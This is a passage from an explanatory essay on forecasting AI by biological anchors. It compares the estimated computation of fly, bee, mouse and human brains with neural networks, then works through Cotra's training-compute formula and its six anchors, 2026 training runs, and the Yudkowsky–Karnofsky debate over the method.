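(7 × 10⁷) ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

or roughly 10¹². Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ becomes 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴. Counting synapses would raise the central figure to 10¹³, because a mouse has about a hundredth as many as a human.

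In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) scaled by weight and got 50,000 MIPS (5 × 10¹⁰ instructions per second) for a gram of rat brain. He allowed 100,000 MIPS for a robot with a "mouselike" mind. Scaling Kurzweil's human figure to a mouse by number of neurons gives 1.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second, which Kurzweil's price formula reaches in 2014.

The same method works for other animals. The table uses 125,000 neurons for a fruit fly, from The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and 6 billion for a macaque monkey, from GeekWire (2025). Moravec, however, used a housefly and did not specify the species of monkey.

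| Animal | Neurons | Share of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Moravec, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1.25 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 10⁸ |
| Mouse | 7 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Monkey | 6 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Human | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |

The two sets of estimates differ by about a factor of ten for every animal, so they give roughly the same ratios between animals. This agreement supports the scale only weakly, because both methods mostly measure brain size. In 2020, $1,000 bought 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is more than a mouse brain needs on most of these estimates. A single H100 chip performs about as many calculations per second as 1,200 mouse brains.

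### Neuron counts across species

Animal species with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* reports that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex predicts a species' intelligence better than brain size does, including brain size relative to the body. Birds show this most clearly. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* explains that birds pack their neurons more densely than other animals, so a small bird brain can hold as many as a much larger primate brain. Moravec's scaling by weight would therefore rate a crow far too low.

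Birds also organise their neurons differently from mammals. Their brains lack the six-layered mammalian cortex, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex circuits probably arose independently in the two groups. Yet ravens plan ahead, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. If two separately evolved designs produce similar abilities from similar numbers of neurons, the number of neurons may matter more than the design.

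In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), 83 people read anonymous descriptions of how four species behave in the wild. The owl monkey and the grey parrot have similar neuron counts, and the squirrel monkey and the macaw have about twice as many. Participants rated the two species with more neurons as more intelligent than the two with fewer, mainly because of tool use, which only the two with more neurons showed. They rated neither birds nor primates as more intelligent overall. The participants were not experts, and the study covered only four species.

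Elephants don't fit the pattern, because they have more neurons than humans. Most of these are in the cerebellum, and humans have more neurons in the cortex, 15 billion to the elephant's 5 billion, according to Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*. The cerebellum's modest energy use is one reason to discount it, but people also discount it because elephants would otherwise outrank humans. A measure adjusted to give the expected ranking isn't evidence for that ranking. Counting only cortical neurons barely changes the mouse figure. A mouse has about 10 million of them, which gives 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

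The cortex also doesn't account for everything a mouse does. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) describes mice that researchers at Stanford bred so that most of the cortex never developed. The animals still walked, explored and responded to their surroundings, and only closer testing revealed problems with fine coordination and memory.

Animal brains all evolved to handle movement, sensing, feeding and avoiding danger. Species with more neurons have other abilities on top of these. Computers don't share this basic set of abilities, so a correlation between computing power and ability among animals may not hold between animals and machines.

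### GPT-3 and the mouse

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky placed it slightly below a mouse brain, counting one parameter as one synapse. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about a sixth of the mouse's roughly one trillion synapses. The two are also close in computing speed. A network of this type needs about two FLOP per parameter for each word or word fragment, so GPT-3 needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to produce three fragments a second.

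GPT-3 sounded to Karnofsky like a person talking without thinking very hard. It could write an essay, which a mouse can't do. But it could not have found seeds in a field, as a mouse does every night, because it had no body or senses and had learned only from text.

The mismatch between the abilities of GPT-3 and a mouse disproves the direct reading of Kurzweil's chart, that equal computing power brings equal abilities. A system's abilities also depend on what it learns from. The mismatch does not disprove the weaker claim that 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for everything a mouse does, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to do those things. It also doesn't show which of the two is more capable, because they had almost no tasks in common.

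Karnofsky suggested watching how AI models compare with animals whose brains are of similar size. If the models seem more capable, forecasters are probably overestimating how large a transformative model must be, and if they seem less capable, forecasters are probably underestimating it. GPT-3 is more capable than such animals at writing but less capable at foraging, so the result depends on the task. This is a problem for the test as well as for the chart, and it raises the separate question of whether abilities lie on one scale.

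Moravec expected machines to acquire abilities in roughly the order that evolution did, but they have not. He predicted that robots with lizardlike minds would handle almost any simple chore by about 2010. Mouselike robots would then learn from reward and punishment, and monkeylike robots would rehearse their actions in simulation. He calculated that the memory of large computers grew as much in a decade as the neuron count of the largest nervous systems had grown every hundred million years. One H100 now has 200 times the power he allowed for the monkey, but machines were writing essays before any robot could do general housework.

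### What bees imply about the brain estimates

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used animals more cautiously in a 2020 draft report that forecast transformative AI from biological anchors, which are quantities of computation taken from biology. Cotra wanted to check whether the report's estimate of the training compute for transformative AI could be wrong by about ten orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were that much lower, the models of 2020 should already have been as capable as primates or large birds, and transformative AI might have been affordable for several years. If it were that much higher, those models should have been far less capable than a fruit fly. Cotra thought vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks while using similar amounts of computation, so an error that large seemed unlikely in either direction.

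The argument assumes that training compute rises with brain size roughly as it does in Cotra's model. Its case against very low compute requirements also holds only for the methods developers were using. McCarthy could have replied that the absence of crow-like machines in 2020 showed only that nobody had written the right program.

As an intern at Open Philanthropy, Eleni Shor examined the bee comparison closely in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021). Shor compared bees and neural networks on few-shot image classification, the task of sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each. Researchers had tested both on it, and learning a new task quickly seems relevant to transformative AI.

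The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture, then flew on to a chamber with four pictures, each with its own tube. The tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. During three days of training, in which each bee earned about 80 rewards, the correct picture was identical to the sample. In the hardest test, the correct picture was only from the same category as the sample, which could be star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They had done no better at matching identical pictures, so Shor suspected that their eyesight limited their performance. From where the bees made their choice, each picture would have had an effective resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

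Shor compared the bees with a neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. After seeing one example from each of five categories, the network classifies 32-by-32-pixel pictures with 72.8% accuracy. Shor estimated that the bees, which scored 60% with four options, would score about 55% with five. The match is imperfect because the network is more accurate than that, even though it was the least accurate one on the list Shor consulted. The bees' pictures may also have been harder to tell apart.

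Shor then estimated the bee's computation from its billion synapses and million neurons, with Carlsmith's figures for human neurons:

- **Synapses:** 10⁹ × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s
- **Firing decisions:** 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s
- **Share used for the task:** about a third of the total, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s
- **One choice, lasting five seconds:** 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

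The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP to classify one picture, 1,000 times less than the bee.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. Shor picked the five seconds somewhat arbitrarily, and if a bee decides in half a second, the factor drops from 1,000 to 100. A third of the brain is roughly the size of the mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's visual processing and learning, and Shor assumed that they were doing nothing else. Carlsmith had guessed that classifying images occupies between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex. If the same is true of the mushroom bodies, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to between 3 and 100.

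Taken at face value, the result suggests that a transformative model would also need only a thousandth of the computation of a human brain, or 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. When Shor put the lower range into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move their median only to about 2045, because the bee estimate was so uncertain.

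Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that the comparison favoured the network, which its makers had trained only for this task. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and it can probably recognise a wider variety of images. It might also know the right answer but choose to fly elsewhere. Shah agreed that a transformative model could likewise do without some human abilities, but he expected it to need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so the reduction in computation would be much smaller. His "wild" guess was that it would need a twentieth as much computation as a human brain, which would still bring the date forward to about 2045.

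Shor saw the result as mild support for using biological anchors. A much larger gap between bee and network would have cast doubt on any extrapolation from brains, but a factor of 1,000 is not much greater than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates. Shah's objection limits this support, because a specialised program can beat an animal at one task by almost any factor, as a pocket calculator beats a person at arithmetic. Such a result is little evidence of how much computation it would take to do everything the animal does.

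### Whether machines missed the insect milestone

Kurzweil's chart had a $1,000 computer reaching insect level in 2001. Piekniewski tested this against the abilities of a bee, which flies for miles through unfamiliar country, finds a particular kind of flower and returns to the hive without satellite navigation, many times a day. He reasoned that an insect-level machine could carry a grenade into enemy territory, pick out a target and fly home. In 2024 the drones in Ukraine still had remote pilots, so he concluded that the insect milestone was at least 23 years late and that human-level AI would come no earlier than the late 2040s.

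Kurzweil's formula has $1,000 buying 10¹⁰ calculations per second, close to Shor's figure for a whole bee, in 2002. Actual prices fell more slowly, but by 2020 $1,000 bought the computing power of several hundred bees, so the hardware was not 23 years late. A drone, unlike a desktop machine, has to carry its computer and power it from a battery, but the main thing missing was software, and on that point Piekniewski has a good case against the chart.

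Armed drones are a poor way to measure the delay, though, because an army may keep a pilot in control even when the software could choose targets itself. People also disagree about which insect behaviour counts. Moravec thought that the 10 MIPS factory robots of the 1990s were already insectlike, if only barely, partly because a moved bar code or a blocked corridor confused them, much as a circular scent trail traps ants. By that standard, machines reached the milestone early, although there was little demand for them.

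Piekniewski's date for human-level AI is even weaker. He added the insect delay to the human date, which makes sense only if machines have to reach the insect stage before the human one. The chart he was criticising rests on the same assumption. By 2024, language models were writing essays and computer programs without having any of a bee's skills.

### Simulated flies and mice

Copying an insect's brain would be a more direct way to get its abilities. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that one graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a simulated fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body.

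Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) reports 91% accuracy in behaviour from a very simple model. The model contains the wiring diagram, connection strengths based on the number of synapses, and a record of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. This suggests that much of what a fly's brain does can be reproduced without the details of real neurons that take a lot of computing power to simulate. However, the wiring diagram came from a brain without a body, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles. Instead, it linked brain activity associated with particular movements to an existing model of a fly's body, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the brain model produces. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the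 project a work in progress.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, and its Japanese partners presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, so running it in real time would take a machine of about

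32 × 4.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Simulating the mouse cortex takes over ten million times the 10¹² FLOP/s estimated for the whole mouse, although the cortex holds only about a seventh of the animal's neurons. The simulation takes so much computation because it divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments.

Despite all that computing, the simulated mouse cortex didn't reproduce any of a mouse's behavior. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes resting-state activity, which researchers intend to use to study diseases such as epilepsy. The model can't rewire its connections, so it can't learn. It also lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that Fugaku could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, but that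 running one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

Zanichelli and colleagues found that simulations of mammal brains are limited by too little memory, slow connections between chips and, above all, a lack of data. Very few datasets record both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. More processing speed would not fix these problems.

### Mice and programs on the same task

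Recent experiments have given mice and AI the same or similar tasks. In the 2025 Mouse vs. AI contest, entrants built programs that searched for a target in a virtual landscape, using small greyscale images that approximate a mouse's eyesight. The organisers had recorded brain activity in mice doing the same task. Half of each program's score came from normal conditions and half from fog, altered lighting and other changes it had not trained on.

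Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* that the winning program scored 95.4%. It was a small network with two image-processing layers and 1.4 million parameters. A larger network with four layers scored 87.7%. One with 24 layers scored only 66% because it had learned the training scenes too closely. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the winning network needs about 7 million FLOP per image. At 30 images a second, that is 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which is one five-thousandth of the mouse figure and close to Moravec's estimate for a housefly.

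In a second competition track, teams competed to best predict activity in the mice's visual cortex. Pham and colleagues won with a network of 17.8 million parameters, more than twelve times as many. Predicting the brain activity took a larger network than doing the task, which fits Carlsmith's distinction between resembling a brain and doing the tasks it does.

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a computer program on behaviour as well as scores. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it got close. The program learned a simulated version by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and received rewards or penalties. The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the program about 80%.

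The mice and the program reached those scores very differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena, often kept to the walls, and in about 28% of runs paused near the entrance before going on. The program visited 21%, never followed the walls and never paused. Han and colleagues made it more cautious by penalising uncertainty and making each bad experience count 200 times as much. Its paths then covered 86% of the same ground as the mice's, up from 21%. They also let GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, control the simulated mouse. Its text described cautious movement, but it then sent the mouse in without any apparent strategy. A forecaster who compared only the success rates would think the program had nearly matched a mouse.

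Language models have improved at rodent tasks since GPT-3. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory experiments, including some with mazes and levers, into maps made of text characters. The models had to work out each goal from rewards alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

The model's scores don't show that it can live like a rat. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. A rat in a water maze has to find a platform it can't see, while the text map marks the platform with a symbol. Each model's score also uses whichever of three map styles gave it the best result on each task.

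Scores do not rise steadily with model size, either. Among the publicly downloadable Qwen models, one with 7 billion parameters scored 68% and one with 72 billion scored 58.5%, though the difference could be chance. Opus 4.7 solved every trial of a memory maze in which rodents manage about 70%. Rats also reach about 70% on a task that requires moving away at a warning signal. Most leading models scored only 10% to 40% on that task, while a simple program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded scored 100%.

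Mice still learn from far less experience than these programs. Mathis describes an experiment in which mice that had explored a labyrinth learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries. The winning program in the foraging contest trained for 1.75 million steps. In the predator arena, a mouse avoided the robot after one blast of air, while the reinforcement-learning program usually needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this to the mouse's millions of years of evolution, which no estimate of its brain's running speed includes.

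## Converting a brain's running cost into a training cost

A newborn has nearly all the neurons it will ever have, but it needs decades of learning before it can do an adult's work. Estimates of the brain's speed leave out both this learning and the evolution that produced a brain capable of it.

For a neural network the two amounts are easy to compare. GPT-3 runs at about 10¹² FLOP/s when it writes three word fragments a second. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion fragments. Training on a fragment takes about three times as much computation as producing one, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each of the 175 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the total is

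3 × 2 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The finished model would have to write without a break for about 10,000 years to use that much.

Moravec's 1998 plan to train a robot's program once and then copy it separates the training cost from the running cost. The speech and text programs of the 1990s already worked this way. They took months or years to train, but customers received copies that were already trained. Moravec expected learning to matter more as programs grew, by analogy with nervous systems. An insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, has room to specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail in a human brain has to come from outside the genome.

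Moravec's factory supercomputer is a thousand times as fast as a robot's processor. If that processor matched his figure for the brain, the supercomputer would perform 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year. Moravec never did this calculation, which would have given an estimate of training compute 22 years before Cotra's.

A trained model can be copied, so the year when a single company or government can pay for the training matters more than the year when $1,000 buys a computer as fast as a brain. If a group of computers took a month to train GPT-3, for example, the same computers could then run more than 100,000 copies of it at once.

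### Cotra's formula

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate that cost for transformative AI (TAI), using the algorithms and network designs of 2020. Most of the estimate comes from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person, on a thousand times the hardware, has the same F.
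- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a small change made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α determine how many horizons of experience a model with P parameters needs. Cotra estimated them from learning theory and from experiments on existing networks, and used 1,700 and 0.8 in a worked example.

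The example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need a few hours to get good at one, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The number of horizons is

1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

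and the training compute is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, on optimistic assumptions, so this model would have cost around $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a program that learns video games.

The formula magnifies any error in the brain estimate. Cotra assumed that models using more compute per second have proportionally more parameters. If matching the brain takes ten times as many FLOP/s as she thought, each second of training takes ten times as much compute and the model needs 6.3 times as many horizons, so total training compute rises 63-fold. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which spans four orders of magnitude, therefore becomes a range of more than seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

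### How long a learner waits for feedback

For a transformative model, Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times the central brain figure, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than nature's. She put P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She derived this figure from how much arithmetic existing networks do per parameter and how many times a second a model would need to act to keep up with human speech and reactions.

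H was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. She considered every value from one second to several years plausible, and training compute is proportional to H. H depends on how long feedback takes. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, while someone who starts a company may wait years to learn whether it worked. Karnofsky reported that the technical reviewers found H the most contentious part of the analysis.

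Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players take a few years. A model that transforms the economy has to learn unfamiliar jobs about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that anyone could write such a good learning algorithm by hand. She expected developers to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model until it becomes a good learner. Evolution did something similar to animals, over generations that lasted months or years. A developer might likewise have to let two models try a profession for a subjective year each to find out which learns it better.

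There are several ways around this. People can reward a good step without waiting for the outcome, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has practised writing a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay without having trained on whole essays. Some tasks also depend less on long-term skill than they seem to. OpenAI's program for the game Dota could train with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

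Most real training would mix skills of different lengths, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training examples goes to the quickest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

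### The six anchors

Cotra split the horizons into short (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to 32 years), and treated each range as a separate hypothesis with its own probability. Her other three hypotheses start from different biological quantities.

The genome anchor keeps a brain-sized F and a horizon of years but reduces P to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which is far easier than searching every possible wiring of a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network like that. She reasoned that mice have a genome of nearly the same size, so on this hypothesis the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, but people had tried to build such models and failed. She still thought the genome might indicate how many long-horizon examples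 an ordinary network needs.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumed 10²¹ of them alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s of seven billion human brains.

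| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, H around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, H around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula, H around one year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
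| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. (A widely read summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.)

Cotra calculated the medians by combining wide probability distributions for all the inputs, so they can differ greatly from the result of multiplying the median inputs. With F at 10¹⁶, P at 3 × 10¹⁴ and H at 32 seconds, the formula gives about 2 × 10³², twenty times the short-horizon figure in the table.

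The weights are personal judgements. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and said she could see someone else putting it closer to a third. A forecaster who accepts all the biology and arithmetic can still get a very different date by changing the weights.

### One human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six. A capable person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that makes

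10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepMind had used about a tenth as much computation to train AlphaStar in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million. Taken literally, the anchor implied that human-level AI would cost about $10 million to train.

Cotra thought this was far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that machines need so much experience. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither system was close to being transformative. Evolution may also give a baby a rough grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a network would have to learn from scratch.

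Another reason came from Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their counterparts in nature. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing a brain than running one, so she wanted a larger correction here than the factor of ten she had applied to F.

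That brought the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's last adjustment came from an argument about markets. If a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it, and if a run a few hundred times larger could, companies would have been rushing to pay for it. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸.

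### Training runs in 2026

Developers passed the raw figure of 10²⁴ in 2022. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the training compute of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. Before Astra, the largest known training run was xAI's for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a single H100 chip at full speed, would take to do the same number of calculations.

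| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 80 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 670 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 32,000 years |

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

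These totals cover only the final run that produced each model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* noted that developers also use compute for experiments, and projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The human figure similarly counts one person's learning but not the evolution that produced the human brain.

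Astra's training used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, almost a thousand times the raw lifetime figure. Underestimating the brain's computing power can't easily explain why training needed so much. Spread over a billion seconds, the training compute comes to nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it exceeds a human lifetime's computation even at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The brain would have to run at something like 10²¹ FLOP/s for a lifetime's computation (10³⁰ FLOP) to be more than today's developers could manage, and Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than that rate.

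The more likely explanation is that a brain learns more from each operation. GPT-3.5 was trained with more than twice a lifetime's compute, and it was useful enough to become ChatGPT, but it could not replace a competent adult in most jobs. So a lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022, even if it is enough for a child. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a developer who trains one model for everyone wants it to know law, medicine and dozens of languages. Some of those thousand lifetimes of compute went towards breadth that no individual has.

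Cotra's adjusted figures are only now being tested. Astra's compute is close to the 10²⁷ that she reached before the market discount, and about a tenth of the final 10²⁸. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, and thought Astra might be the model that marked its arrival. If Brockman is right, the anchor to which Cotra gave 5% came closest. But she was forecasting something that would raise economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year, and that has not happened yet. Her medians also assume the algorithms of 2020. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected their efficiency to double every two to three years, so on her assumptions one FLOP in 2026 should achieve as much as four to eight did in 2020.

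By this formula, today's training runs are still small. With a horizon of 32 seconds and Cotra's ratio of computation to parameters, 10²⁷ FLOP is the right amount to train a model with about 350 billion parameters that runs at 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. Training the brain-sized model Cotra had in mind would take 10³¹ FLOP, 10,000 times Astra's compute, even at the short-horizon median. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10³¹ FLOP in less than six years, although nobody has shown how to pay for one that large.

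The market argument looks much weaker now. Companies in 2020 could have bought 10²⁶ FLOP for about a billion dollars, and Cotra took their failure to do so as evidence that a training run of that size would not be worth much. Within a few years they were spending far more than that, and models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP became the basis of a large industry. Companies in 2020 may not have known what such a run would produce. A run of that size might also have disappointed them with the algorithms they had then, in which case Cotra's inference was better than it looks.

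### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain needs doesn't help predict how much a machine will need. He compared this to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

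Yudkowsky cited earlier forecasts that had used the same trick. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level machines around 2010, because a supercomputer would by then match the brain's speed. A 2006 estimate instead counted evolution's computation and gave a much later date. Each began with a reasonable fact about biology, but Yudkowsky thought neither fact had any bearing on when someone would work out how to build human-level AI. He expected its eventual builders to use a method that nobody could yet describe, and he thought the computation that method would need could not be estimated from what it takes to train a giant network with 2020 methods. He also noted that Cotra's median of about 2050 was thirty years away, about as far off as people have always tended to put human-level AI.

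The objection is strongest against the choice between anchors. One lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution took 10⁴¹, and no fact about brains determines which one a training run resembles. Cotra relied on judgements about machine learning to choose within that range of 17 orders of magnitude, so most of the information in her forecast comes from those judgements, not from biology.

But "no information" is too strong. Christiano's comparisons suggest that the costs of things built by both engineers and nature tend to differ by a few orders of magnitude, not twenty. This is weak evidence, because it comes from technologies that engineers had already got working. Still, someone who knew only the lifetime figure and Christiano's range for manufacturing would have guessed 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP for human-level AI. In 2026, training runs are near the bottom of that range and people seriously disagree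 about whether the resulting models are human-level, so the guess does not look useless. The watts comparison would have given no guess, since computers have had 20 watts of power from the beginning.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that the method bounds the date rather than pinpointing it, and he made this the title of a follow-up for sceptical readers. Cotra's model estimates the cost of a crude approach, in which someone trains an enormous network by trial and error until it can do the hardest things people do. If that would work, AI should arrive by the time the approach becomes affordable, or sooner if someone finds a cleverer method. Yudkowsky's point that AI's builders will use computation differently from a brain does not undermine this argument, because they would choose a different method only if it were easier. According to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the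 Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, his critique would make the expected wait drastically shorter, which is compatible with an upper limit.

The limit is only as good as the claim that the crude approach would work. Evolution provides the best support for it, since evolution did produce human intelligence. But Ahuja and Schmidt collected several reasons why repeating the process might cost more than 10⁴¹ FLOP:

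- Cotra counted nervous systems and not the world they lived in. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating an environment would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰.
- Evolution may have been lucky. Only on planets where it produced intelligence is there anyone to do the calculation, so Earth's history may be a poor guide to how often it succeeds. Ege Erdil thought this could add up to six orders of magnitude.
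- Erdil also calculated a ceiling from the sunlight that has reached the Earth, using Landauer's minimum energy for each operation, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the actual efficiency of a brain, which lowered the ceiling to 6 × 10⁴⁰.

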